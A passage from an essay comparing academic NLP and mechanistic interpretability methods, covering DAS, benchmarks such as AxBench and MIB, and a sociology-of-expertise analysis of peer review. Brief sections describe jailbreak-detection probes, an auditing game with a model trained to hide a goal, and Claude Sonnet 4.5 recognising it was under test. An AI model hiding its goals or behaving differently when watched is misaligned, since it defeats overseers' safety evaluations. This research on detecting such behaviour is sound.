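In the fourth step, Wu and colleagues applied the check to the toy network's third unit, which both sides agree carries the signal. The direction $(0, 0, 1)$ splits into a nullspace part $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$ and a row-space part $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching with the row-space part keeps only 20% of the effect. With $x = 1$ and $x' = 5$, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the check would classify the third unit as an illusion.

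But this figure depends on leaving the row-space part at its original length. Makelov's team rescaled it to length one. This removes the problem, although Wu and colleagues, who mention the rescaling in a footnote, say it makes the problem worse. The rescaled vector is $(0, 2, 1)/\sqrt{5}$, and patching along it gives an output of exactly $x'$. The supposedly illusory direction $(1, 1, 0)$ has a row-space part that points the same way, so it also passes the check. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, more than the third unit does. The counterexample therefore fails against the check that Makelov's team used, but a weaker objection remains, because the check does not distinguish the two directions in this network.

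It can if one treats the first two units as an MLP layer and the third as the residual stream that bypasses it. The layer's output weights are then $(0, 2)$, and the row-space part of $(1, 1)$ is the second unit alone. Patching that unit has no effect because it is always zero, and replacing both units has no effect either. Whether the direction counts as an illusion therefore depends on which units one groups together as a component.

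Makelov and colleagues had acknowledged that the distinction in the toy network was artificial, and showed that rotating the hidden units makes the "illusory" direction look like the one that carries the signal. For real models, they defended the usual boundaries by citing evidence that attention heads and MLP layers do different kinds of work.

Wu and colleagues used a rotation to support their fifth step. In their coordinates, the three hidden units contribute $x$, $-x$ and $x$ to the output, so the network copies its input in two ways and cancels one of them. Patching along $(1, 1, 0)$ changes the first $x$ to $x'$, and the sum becomes $x'$. On this view, the patch changes a real part of the computation. Makelov's team thought such exact cancellation was unlikely to be common in trained models. Their argument also implied that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components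 would contain a direction of this kind, and they found it hard to believe that all those layers took part in the task.

### Objections to the experiments

Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they took as a failure to find anything. They pointed out that the logit difference can change a lot without affecting the answer. For example, it halves if the probability of the right name falls from 50.5% to 50.25%. That is correct, but GPT-2's probabilities were much less evenly split in this experiment. Its average logit difference of about 3.3 means odds of roughly 27 to 1 for the right name, and reducing that difference by 46.7% would lower the odds to about 6 to 1.

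Their own results make it harder to dismiss a low score. They ran DAS on the same task and also got about 70% accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. But every individual attention head in layer 8 scored 0%, including heads 6 and 10, which Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the position signal. Those two heads together scored less than 20%, although leaving them out of the full set lowered accuracy the most. Evidently a component can supply part of a signal without being able to flip an answer by itself, which was the reason Makelov's team gave for measuring the logit difference.

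The objection to the factual-recall experiment is stronger. Makelov's team trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues replied that such a direction only has to make the model return the other subject's answer, so a perfect score reveals nothing interesting about how the model recalls facts. They would have trained on many facts and tested on different ones. Makelov's team partly concedes this in the conference version, writing that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. The indirect-object result doesn't have this weakness, because the team tested it on new sentences.

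### What the two sides disagreed about

The exchange was friendly. In the first version of their paper, Makelov, Lange and Nanda thanked Geiger, who later became a co-author on both sides, for challenging their framing. The reply thanks all three for comments on a draft and calls their work "extremely valuable".

Both sides accept that DAS can find the position signal in the residual stream, that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little or nothing to it, and that patches like the one in the toy network will often be possible in MLP layers. Neither thinks it is enough for a patch to change the output on the training examples. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS at bottlenecks such as the residual stream, where no earlier component can bypass the patch, and checking the result with other kinds of experiments.

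The two teams still disagree about whether "illusion" is the right word, mainly because they want different things from an explanation. Makelov's team want it to describe the route the model takes to its answer on ordinary inputs, so they consider a patch misleading if it opens a new route. Wu and colleagues accept a simple causal model as an explanation if it correctly predicts what the network does under a chosen set of interventions, so several different models can explain the same network. Evidence mattered for the choice of score and the design of the factual-recall experiment, but it couldn't settle this question, because the two teams got nearly the same results on the indirect-object task.

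The experiment with random weights comes closest to giving a reason to prefer one side. If DAS finds a direction regardless of what the layer has learned, then finding one is weak evidence of what the layer has learned, under either idea of explanation. The reply does not discuss this experiment.

Later researchers have asked a similar question about causal abstraction in general. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* reports that nonlinear maps between networks and algorithms gave perfect interchange intervention accuracy on the indirect-object task, even for randomly initialized language models that cannot do the task. DAS allows only linear maps, so this result doesn't refute it.

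## How methods from both groups compare on shared tests

Makelov's and Geiger's teams disagreed about a method even when their results nearly matched. Since 2025, researchers in both groups have also compared methods by scoring many of them on the same models and data.

### What a benchmark can measure

"Good" interpretability research can mean research that is correct, novel, reproducible or useful. A finding is correct if the model works the way the researchers describe, novel if nobody had established it before, and reproducible if other people get the same result when they repeat the work. It is useful if it helps someone do something, such as block harmful requests. A study can have some of these qualities without the others. For example, a probe may make a useful alarm even if the model never uses the information the probe reads.

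A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, data and scoring rules. It measures usefulness most directly, though only for its own tasks. It can also measure correctness if its builders know the right answer, for instance because they trained a network to use a particular circuit. Nobody knows the right answer for ordinary language models, so researchers check whether interventions have the effects that an explanation predicts. Public data and code make a benchmark's scores easy to reproduce, but they don't show whether the results in each method's original paper can be reproduced. The scores don't measure novelty, because giving an existing method such as a probe a new name doesn't change its score.

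### Detecting and steering concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared more than a dozen methods at detecting whether a text contains a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, and at steering a model to include the concept in its answers. It tested two layers in each of two Gemma-2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Most of the team worked at Stanford, and Wu, Geiger and Potts helped develop DAS.

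The team sampled 500 concepts for each layer from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written labels for SAE features. For each concept, a language model wrote texts that contained it, and the team combined these with ordinary texts to make 144 training examples. The detection test also included harder texts that used a related word in a different sense. The team scored detection by the chance that a method rates a random text with the concept above a random text without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

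For steering, the models answered ten ordinary instructions per concept while the researchers changed their activations. Another language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 for the concept ($c$), for following the instruction ($i$) and for fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\text{score} = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5, but a single zero makes the score zero, so a method can't do well by making the model repeat "Golden Gate Bridge" over and over.

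The averages over the four layers include these:

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with training examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
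| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

AxBench introduces ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering the model. Difference in means subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it. Zou and colleagues introduced LAT for representation engineering.

Asking the model to mention the concept worked best for steering, and its lead over ReFT-r1 was greater in the larger model. At layer 10 of the smaller model, prompting scored 0.698 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.633. At layer 20 of the larger model, prompting scored 1.075 and ReFT-r1 scored 0.630. The linear probe was among the best methods for detecting concepts but steered worse than an SAE feature, another case in which finding information in a model did not mean finding a direction that controls its behavior.

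The SAE's low detection score comes largely from its feature labels. If Neuronpedia's label for a feature is wrong, the benchmark tests the feature on a concept it doesn't represent. When Wu and colleagues used the training examples to choose the feature, the same SAE's detection score rose from 0.695 to 0.917, but its steering did not improve. They acknowledged that the automatic labels lean toward single tokens and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains part of the SAE's poor performance.

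Word counts scored 0.914 on the detection test without using a model's activations. Wu and colleagues attribute this to statistical patterns in text written by language models. Because a method can do well using vocabulary alone, a high score is weak evidence that it reads a model's internals well.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) published a partial rebuttal, *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their own questions with words such as "baseball". They measured how often each feature was active in each post, then looked for the tag that best matched the posts where it was active most often. They also discarded features that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. With the remaining features, they steered the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model nearly as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

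This supports the view that bad labels lowered SAEs' scores in AxBench. But Jørgensen and Hansen kept the features that best matched a tag, while Wu and colleagues had sampled from a list, so the newer result shows only that some SAE features steer well. The concepts and layers also differed. AxBench reports choosing the steering strength separately for each concept, although Jørgensen and Hansen say it used one strength for all features and present their own feature-by-feature choice as an improvement. They argue more convincingly that prompting has an advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions.

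### SAE probes against ordinary probes

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025), MI researchers ran the most extensive test of SAEs as detectors, with Neel Nanda as senior author and Max Tegmark as a co-author. They collected 113 classification tasks, such as recognizing front-page headlines or telling whether one sentence follows from another. They mainly used Gemma-2-9B and repeated the central results on Llama-3.1-8B.

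The researchers trained an ordinary probe on the model's activations at the last token. For the sparse autoencoder (SAE) probe, they ran the SAE and trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes. They expected the SAE probe to help when data were scarce or unreliable, since a classifier that starts from meaningful features should need fewer examples.

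If they had tried many SAE probes and reported the best test score, chance alone would have made SAEs look good. So they imagined someone who picks the best of five standard classifiers for each task using validation data. They then added SAE probes to the choices and checked whether the chosen method's test score rose. With up to 1,024 training examples per task, an SAE probe was chosen on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly.

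SAE probes also gave no meaningful average gain at any setting when the team reduced the training data to as few as two examples, made one class much rarer than the other, or mislabeled up to half the training examples. On eight tasks where the test texts differed from the training texts, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. One feature recognized the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, scoring 0.99 on the same scale as AxBench's detection test. It scored only 0.64 on French translations of the texts because it did not respond to the French phrase.

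Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary probes on a single dataset. They combined information from all of a text's tokens by taking each SAE feature's highest value, and did the same with each dimension of the raw activations. Kantamneni and colleagues found that this method works poorly for raw activations, whose individual dimensions usually have no special meaning. On 60 of their tasks, SAE probes that used all the tokens beat a last-token baseline 19.6% of the time. The figure fell to 8.7% after the team added a baseline that learns which tokens to attend to.

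Yonatan Belinkov had complained about missing baselines in representation engineering, and this case shows why they matter, because a weak baseline made a new method look better than an old one. Kantamneni's team had earlier been more optimistic. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they described their results as substantially more negative than those in an earlier post. They also warned that an SAE's accuracy in rebuilding activations may be a poor guide to its usefulness. The probing paper compares eight SAE designs published over about two years. The newer ones were slightly better for probing, but the difference was not statistically significant.

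### DeepMind's change of direction

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Nanda's team at Google DeepMind reached a similar conclusion on a safety task. They reported that SAEs did worse than linear probes at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts when the prompts differed from those in training. They published this informally because they didn't think it would make a good paper. They said linear probes worked very well and took little compute, and announced that they were giving fundamental SAE research lower priority for now.

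Nanda told 80,000 Hours that the test used jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's refusals. A probe that works only on jailbreaks from its training data would be nearly useless, so the team tested on new ones. They found that the model often represented the request as harmful even when it went on to help. The interviewer mentioned a detection rate of 99.9%, and Nanda warned that this would impress people more than it should, since attackers had not yet had much chance to design prompts that fool the probes.

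Nanda switched to probes partly because of cost. A monitor has to run every time someone uses the model, so one that doubled the cost of each use would be impractical. He also said that probes significantly predate MI, and he praised recent work by Hoagy Cunningham, the lead author of one of the 2023 SAE papers, showing that probes work on Anthropic's most advanced models. Two prominent MI researchers had taken up a method that academic NLP researchers had long used.

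Nanda later described this as a change in how his team chooses what to work on. In his talk on pragmatic interpretability, he said the team spent the first half of 2024 improving scores for how well SAEs reconstruct a model, and that he learned little from it. The team then began to ask what people could do with an SAE. He now recommends following one's curiosity for about two weeks, then looking for an objective task that can show whether the idea is true and useful. A practical task helps test whether an idea about a model is correct, because a researcher with a false idea will often fail at the task. But other tests are still needed, since word counts passed AxBench's detection test without revealing anything about the models.

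### Circuits and causal variables

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*) to test methods that try to explain how a model does a task. The tasks include the indirect-object sentences, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. They used four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1 8B, but did not test every method on every model.

One part of the benchmark compares ways of finding circuits. Write $m(N)$ for the full model's logit difference, $m(C)$ for the difference when only the circuit $C$ works normally, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the difference when no component does. The circuit's faithfulness is

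$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If these values are 4, 3 and 0, the faithfulness is 0.75. A single circuit could score well simply by including most of the model, so Mueller and colleagues had each method produce circuits of many sizes, starting with 0.1% of the connections. They then calculated two scores:

- **Distance from the model:** the average gap between $f$ and 1, where 0 is best.
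- **Performance:** the average of $f$ itself, where higher is better.

Earlier researchers often confused how well a circuit does the task with how well it describes the full model. A circuit that leaves out the heads working against the right answer can have a faithfulness well above 1, which means it does the task better than the full model but describes the model worse.

On the indirect-object task, some of the distances were:

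| Method | GPT-2 small | Qwen-2.5 0.5B | Gemma-2 2B | Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.74 |
| Activation patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| Attribution patching with integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| Information flow routes | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.83 |

Attribution patching with integrated gradients was the best method overall. It uses gradients from several points between two inputs, which makes its estimates more accurate. Information flow routes, a method from two NLP researchers, finds components with similar vectors without intervening on the model. It usually beat random circuits, but not on this task in the two largest models.

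Exact activation patching did surprisingly badly on Qwen, given that attribution patching only approximates it. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Activation patching also tests connections one at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

The benchmark includes one case where methods can be checked against a known answer, a small network trained to use a particular circuit. A version of attribution patching with integrated gradients scored 0.81 at telling the circuit's connections from the others, while random circuits scored 0.44. This is the benchmark's most direct measure of correctness, though a network built for the purpose may be easier to explain than an ordinary one.

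The other part of MIB asks where a model stores a variable. Someone adding 17 and 25 gets 12 from the last digits and carries a one. To test a location that supposedly stores the carried digit, a researcher replaces its value with the one from 30 + 47, where there is nothing to carry. If the hypothesis is right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The table shows the percentage of such interventions that gave the predicted answer, averaged over layers:

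| What the researchers changed | Multiple-choice answer, Gemma-2 | Country of a city, Gemma-2 | Carried digit, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions found by DAS | 95 | 57 | 54 |
| Selected neurons | 84 | 53 | 47 |
| Selected SAE features | 73 | 49 | 38 |
| Selected principal components | 57 | 47 | 37 |
| Whole activation vector | 61 | 49 | 35 |

DAS did best on nearly every task, and SAE features were generally no better than neurons. Mueller and colleagues don't find DAS's results surprising, because only DAS used the hypothesis to learn its directions. With SAEs, they could use the hypothesis only to choose among existing features. No method worked well for the carried digit, and on Gemma-2 every method was at chance, so these models may not use a carried digit to add numbers.

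The BlackboxNLP workshop used MIB for a competition in 2025. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that three teams entered the circuit part and one entered the causal-variable part. Combining several circuit-finding methods gave some of the best performance scores, but no method scored best on both measures. In the causal-variable part, nonlinear extensions of DAS raised the average score for locating a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%. Arad and colleagues warn that such a flexible method might learn the variable itself rather than find it in the model, an old problem with powerful probes. A higher score here could therefore mean a worse explanation, and they call for more controls.

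### What SAEs may find that probes don't

Researchers need to know which concept they are looking for before they can train a probe or use DAS. They can train an SAE without choosing a concept first, so its features might include something they hadn't thought of. Nanda defended SAEs on these grounds in the talk, saying that his team found them "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected hypotheses, but that simpler methods beat them for detecting or changing a known concept. AxBench, the SAE probing study and MIB all begin with a known concept or a stated hypothesis, so they don't test how well SAEs suggest new ones.

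His best evidence, which he described to 80,000 Hours, is an "auditing game" that Sam Marks and others ran at Anthropic. They trained a language model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams of researchers to find it. Only some of the teams could use an SAE, and one of those won. One of its members, who was in New York, finished before his colleagues on the West Coast started work.

This is a realistic test of discovery, but a contest between a few teams can't separate the effect of the tool from the skill of the people using it. The Pacific colleagues formed a separate team and did less well. Semantic search, which finds passages by their meaning, was also a good baseline for the game, so the win is weaker evidence for SAEs in particular.

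Kantamneni's team noticed possible problems in two datasets by looking at SAE features. One feature responded to ungrammatical text and often disagreed with the labels in a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. The team had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and their majority vote disagreed with 25% of the labels. In the other dataset, a feature that seemed to distinguish human writing from ChatGPT's responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts more often ended in a period and the human texts in a space, so a classifier could tell them apart without learning anything about style.

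In both cases, the researchers noticed the problem because of an SAE feature and later found that logistic regression could reveal it too. They concluded that SAEs had no special advantage. But a problem is easier to find with a simple method once one knows it exists, so the examples still partly support the defense. The team also saw a practical advantage in the ready-made descriptions of SAE features, though these can mislead. For example, a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly had a label about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

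### Who built the tests and who won

Each test has features that favor its builders' methods. Academic NLP researchers led AxBench, and their own method, ReFT-r1, steered better than the other single-direction methods. ReFT-r1 learns from labelled examples, which AxBench supplies. Geiger co-led MIB and had developed DAS, which is trained to maximize the measure MIB uses for causal variables. Both teams took some precautions. For AxBench, Wu and colleagues took their concepts from a list of SAE features and thanked Nanda for advice on choosing features. For MIB, Mueller and colleagues thanked Nanda for feedback and kept some of the test data private.

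Researchers from the group that had promoted SAEs ran the SAE probing study, and its main finding matches that of the tests by NLP researchers. Both found that current SAEs are usually worse than simpler supervised methods when the concept is known, so the result is unlikely to come from either group's preferences.

However, neither group's methods did consistently better. Difference in means, which Wu and colleagues credit to Samuel Marks and Tegmark on the MI side, beat SAEs at both concept detection and steering. Two methods came from academic NLP: linear probes, which were poor at steering, and information flow routes, which did badly at finding circuits. Whether a method used labels predicts the results better than its origin does, because most of the methods that did well at detecting concepts or locating variables learned from labelled examples or a stated hypothesis.

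The best-scoring method for finding circuits came from work by both groups. Nanda proposed attribution patching in 2023 as a faster substitute for activation patching, which Vig and colleagues had used in NLP. Other MI researchers adapted it to connections between components and published the result at BlackboxNLP. Michael Hanna, Sandro Pezzelle and Belinkov, who work in NLP, then added integrated gradients, originally a saliency method, and presented their version at the MI workshop at ICML. Both groups therefore deserve equal credit for its score. NLP researchers led MIB, and AI safety organizations helped fund it.

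### Whether any of it has made AI safer

In August 2025, Christopher Potts, a co-author of AxBench and of the work on DAS, wrote the discussion paper *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* for a meeting that Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire organized. He argued that interpretability had already led to better models. For example, he credited the discovery of induction heads with improvements to state space models, an alternative to transformers. But he could not yet point to a success story in AI safety.

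Potts's example was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had begun flattering users excessively. As far as the public knew, people noticed the problem from the model's behavior and fixed it by changing its training and instructions, without finding a circuit or examining any activations. Potts wrote that if he were responsible for judging a model's risks, he would rely on adversarial testing of its behavior in the near term and treat interpretability as a serious long-term investment. He applied this judgment to the whole field, including the methods he had helped develop.

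Nanda's talk describes a case that came after Potts wrote. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behavior, but the model had recognized that it was being tested. Researchers compared its activations on prompts about being in a test with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop treating the tests as tests, so the researchers could use the tests again.

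This is closer to what Potts asked for, because researchers used a model's internals to repair a safety test. But Nanda was describing another company's work and gave no figures for how much the test results changed. The method that worked was much like difference in means, one of AxBench's simple baselines. Nanda took this case as evidence against the ambitious program of reverse engineering whole models, which he said had contributed nothing to it.

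## Who is able to judge whose work

The two groups made most of their judgments of each other's work before they shared any benchmarks, so those judgments depended heavily on what the judges knew about the work. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied what people need to know to judge experts, and they set out their account in a 2002 paper, *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, and a 2007 book, *Rethinking Expertise*.

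### Kinds of expertise

Contributory expertise is the ability to do the work of a specialism. A contributory expert in probing has trained probes and seen people draw wrong conclusions from them, and can produce a study that other specialists take seriously. Interactional expertise is fluency in a specialism's language and reasoning without the ability to do the work. People gain it by talking with practitioners for a long time. Collins gained his among physicists trying to detect gravitational waves. In 2000 he had a heated technical argument with Barry Barish, the director of the LIGO detector project, about whether the physicists had learned enough about noise from a 40-meter prototype to build instruments 4 kilometers long.

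Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, argue that, for making technical judgments, an interactional expert can understand a practice as well as its practitioners do. The strongest form of the claim is that no test using language alone could tell the two kinds of expert apart. They didn't really believe this, so they looked for a case where it would fail by running imitation games in which blind people answered questions as if they could see. They were surprised that the claim did not fail even there. They admit that it is hard to prove, since one would have to show that a person's understanding came only from talk.

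Reading a field's papers is not enough to be able to judge them. Thomas and Buckmaster (2013), in *Expertise and public policy*, explain what Collins and Evans call primary source knowledge, which people get from journal articles without meeting the researchers. The articles are difficult, so readers who get through them feel a sense of mastery, but they have no way of knowing whether specialists consider those articles important.

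Collins and Evans also describe several ways of judging other people's expertise. Technical connoisseurship is the ability to judge skilled work without being able to produce it. An architect who has never laid a tile may still be able to tell whether a tiler has done a good job. Downward discrimination means judging people who know less about a subject than the judge does. *Expertise revisited II* (Collins, Evans and Weinel, 2016) gives the example of a protester who thought genetically modified crops would be radioactive because their developers had used radioactive markers, a claim that takes only a little science to reject.

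Referred expertise is expertise from one specialism that someone applies in another. Collins and colleagues now divide it into technical skills and knowledge of how scientists behave. A physicist who brings technical skills to a new field must also learn that field's language, but a manager can apply the second kind without doing so. An experienced manager knows that people who champion an approach often insist that it is ready to use and that rival ideas won't work, and knows when to discount these claims.

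Collins and Evans trust downward judgments most because the judge knows enough to see what the other person is missing. People who judge upward lack that knowledge and often don't notice, so they trust their own verdict too much. Sideways judgments, between people with different but comparable expertise, tend to lead to arguments that nobody can settle. Collins and colleagues say that even a sound downward judgment can only exclude people who know too little to take part, not rank those who know enough.

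Experts may also judge weak performers badly. *Adaptation and fallibility in experts' judgments of novice performers* (2017) reports that expertise can make competition judges less accurate. The proposed explanation is that experts get used to nearly ideal performances and become worse at telling lower-level ones apart. Research papers are not competition performances, but an expert might similarly be right that a set of papers is weak and still misjudge which of them is best.

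### Objections from Wynne and Jasanoff

Collins and Evans wanted technical questions left to people with relevant expertise, with or without credentials. One of their main examples was Brian Wynne's study of sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. Government scientists dealing with contaminated pastures had ignored what the farmers knew about sheep and the local hills. Collins and Evans considered the farmers uncertified experts who should have taken part in the technical discussion.

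Wynne replied in 2003 that this accepted the scientists' definition of the problem. Someone has to decide what the question is before anyone can ask who has the expertise to answer it, and he thought that decision belonged in principle to "every democratic citizen". Sheila Jasanoff, another scholar of science and society, objected the same year that institutions such as courts and government agencies help decide what counts as expertise, and that they do so differently in different countries. An analyst therefore can't treat expertise as simply something people have and sort it into types. She also saw public participation as a way to hold experts to account, which is a reason for it even when the public has no special knowledge to add.

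Collins and colleagues partly accommodate Wynne's point by separating two decisions. They leave it to politics to decide which problems matter, but want experts to decide which fields a problem requires. The scientists in Cumbria had treated the problem as one of radioactive isotopes in soil and plants. If they had treated it as one of the ecology of sheep farming on radioactive pastures, they would have needed the farmers. Collins and colleagues concede that experts can choose the wrong fields, and suggest that social scientists help them choose.

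Interpretability researchers have a similar problem. One researcher may want an end-to-end account of a computation, while another wants to know whether a model has learned grammatical agreement. Finding out which of them has more expertise doesn't show which question is better. Jasanoff's objection also applies, because a reviewer for an ACL conference and a commenter on the Alignment Forum have different ideas of who counts as a peer. A reviewer of the book argued in American Scientist in 2008 that Collins and Evans's account makes sense when one specialty is clearly relevant, but works less well when several are in contention. Academic NLP interpretability and mechanistic interpretability (MI) are in the second situation.

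### Whether either group judges downward

To judge the other group's work as a superior, a researcher would need that group's expertise and more. Few of the recorded judgments come from such researchers. Neel Nanda began his 2022 comparison by warning that he knew mechanistic interpretability much better than the rest of interpretability, so by his own account he was judging as a peer at best.

The NLP researchers who complained about rediscovery were better placed to judge, because they knew the older literature well. They had to understand a new paper to recognize an old result in it, but they didn't need to be able to write the paper themselves. They were therefore qualified to say that two findings overlapped, but not that mechanistic interpretability research was worse in general, which would have required knowing how circuit researchers tell good work from bad.

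Some researchers have both kinds of expertise. Yonatan Belinkov surveyed the probing literature, co-wrote two of the main papers on patching, and helped develop a leading method for finding circuits. Nanda has since worked on probes for an Othello-playing network and helped run a large comparison of probes and sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Either could judge a weak paper on probing or patching from a position of greater expertise. But not everyone in their groups shares that expertise. Collins and Evans hold that people acquire expertise by taking part in a practice or its language, so a colleague of Belinkov's who has only trained probes does not gain expertise in patching from his work on it.

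### Three judges

Suppose a probing specialist has to review a paper like the one on the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small. She has trained models and designed controls herself, so she can tell whether the researchers tested the circuit on new sentences and whether a random circuit of the same size would have done as well. She is using referred expertise, which is experience from one field applied to another. Similarly, in Physics World's *spot the physicist*, a reviewer of Collins and Evans's book argued that a physicist from another field would referee a paper on gravitational waves better than a sociologist who had only learned to talk about them, because experience of doing physics and handling data would count for more.

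The specialist may still misread the interventions. If she doesn't know about backup heads, she might conclude that the name movers hardly mattered, because disabling them had little effect. To judge this part of the paper, she needs either experience with patching or long conversations with people who have it.

Suppose a circuit researcher who has not read the probing literature reviews a study in which a large probe identifies parts of speech very accurately. He can train such a probe in an afternoon, so he may feel like a contributory expert. He will probably make the good objection that the model might not use the information, and he knows how to test whether it does. But he may not think to ask how the same probe does on Hewitt and Liang's control task.

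A mechanistic interpretability researcher who criticizes a probing paper for lacking an intervention might also assume that most probing research lacks one, because he has never heard of amnesic probing, which does intervene. His criticism of the paper would be correct, but he would be wrong about the field. Reading a few probing papers first would help, though it might also make him overconfident about how well he knows the field.

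A funder choosing between proposals from the two groups may have no contributory expertise in either field. Collins and colleagues say that people usually regard peer reviewers and committee members as primarily interactional experts, and *Rethinking Expertise, by Harry Collins and Robert Evans*, a National Association of Scholars review of the book, gives reviewers at funding agencies as an example. But a grant officer who has spent years talking only with MI researchers has interactional expertise in only one of the two fields. She understands what a circuits proposal promises and why people find it exciting, but she reads a probing proposal as an outsider.

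Her experience as a manager helps her discount exaggerated promises from both sides. She could also look at credentials, track record and experience, the outward signs that Collins and Evans recommend to people without technical knowledge. But degrees and conference papers favor academics, while recommendations from people she already knows favor MI researchers. She would do better to send each proposal to a reviewer from each group and ask both reviewers to name specific flaws and specific earlier results. If they disagree, she could consult someone who has done both kinds of research.

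### Quality or loyalty

Competent judges can still be biased. Collins found that gravitational-wave physicists decided whose results to believe partly on social grounds, such as a scientist's past failures, nationality, and style of presentation, and the size and prestige of the scientist's university. Some of these are informative, since a laboratory that has made mistakes may make more. But people know reputations best within their own group, so they may overlook a doubt about an insider's work that they would hold against a stranger's.

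Researchers who judge the quality of others' work should identify a defect, explain what difference it makes, and hold their own group to the same standard. Belinkov complained about a specific defect in representation engineering, the missing baselines, but Stephen Casper reported dismissive talk of "traditional interpretability" that identified none. Judgments against a researcher's own side are also informative, such as the MI researchers' negative results on SAE probes.

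A reviewer's loyalty to a method is harder to detect than loyalty to people. For *New Light on Old Boys* (1991), G. D. L. Travis and Collins observed committees that awarded grants for Britain's Science and Engineering Research Council. Earlier critics of peer review had worried about favoritism between people from the same institutions, but Travis and Collins drew attention to "cognitive particularism", in which reviewers favor proposals from their own school of thought. They considered this bias more important because it can affect the direction of science as well as who gets the money.

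Their evidence comes from observing committee meetings, so it shows how this kind of favoritism can work but not how common it is. It also can't fully separate bias from honest belief. Researchers often join a school of thought because they think its methods work, so they naturally prefer proposals that use them. An MI researcher who gives a probing paper a low score for lacking interventions may be favoring his own school, but he may also be right about the paper.

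Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci tested the effect of names and institutions more directly in *Peer-Review Practices of Psychological Journals* (1982). They took 12 published articles by psychologists from prestigious American departments, one from each of 12 journals. They replaced the authors' names and institutions with invented ones and resubmitted each article to the journal that had published it 18 to 32 months earlier. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized a resubmission, so nine articles went through full review. The journals rejected eight of them, often for "serious methodological flaws".

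This looks like strong evidence that the famous names had helped the first time, but the journals rejected about 80% of submissions anyway. If each of the nine articles had independently had an 80% chance of rejection, the chance of at least eight rejections would have been

$$9 \times 0.8^8 \times 0.2 + 0.8^9 \approx 0.44$$

So the result would also be expected if reviewers mostly decided at random. Peters and Ceci did not resubmit a comparable set of articles under the original names, which would have helped separate the two explanations.

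Reviewers disagree a lot even when they don't know who wrote a paper. As chairs of NeurIPS 2021, a large machine learning conference, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues randomly chose 10% of submissions and gave each to two independent committees (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, 2023). Reviewers couldn't see the authors' names. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, 203 (23.0%) were accepted by only one committee.

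Each committee accepted about 22.7% of the papers. If they had chosen at random at that rate, they would have disagreed on $2 \times 0.227 \times 0.773$, or 35.1%, of them. They disagreed less often than that, but 50.6% of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. Cortes and Lawrence duplicated 170 of 1,678 submissions in 2014 and found similar figures (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021).

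Many of the disagreements between the two committees in 2021 concerned borderline papers. In other cases, one committee found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as closely related earlier work. So a reviewer who misses earlier work does not necessarily belong to a group that ignores the literature. Beygelzimer and colleagues also mention a survey in which co-authors disagreed roughly a third of the time about which of their joint papers was better.

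The experiment has some weaknesses. For 50 papers, the authors replied only to the committee that had given higher scores, which may have increased the disagreement. The chairs received feedback on only 99 of the 203 disputed papers. The experiment also can't show whether either group is biased against the other, because reviewers saw no names and the report does not separate out interpretability papers. It does show that a single rejection gives an NLP researcher at a machine learning conference, or an MI researcher at ACL, little reason to blame reviewers' group loyalties.

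### A test with swapped bylines

Researchers could measure loyalty by giving the same interpretability paper to reviewers from both groups, with an academic NLP laboratory in the byline of some copies and an MI organization in the byline of others. Write $r_{NM}$ for the average score that NLP reviewers give the version with the MI byline, and name the other three averages in the same way. The preference for one's own group is then

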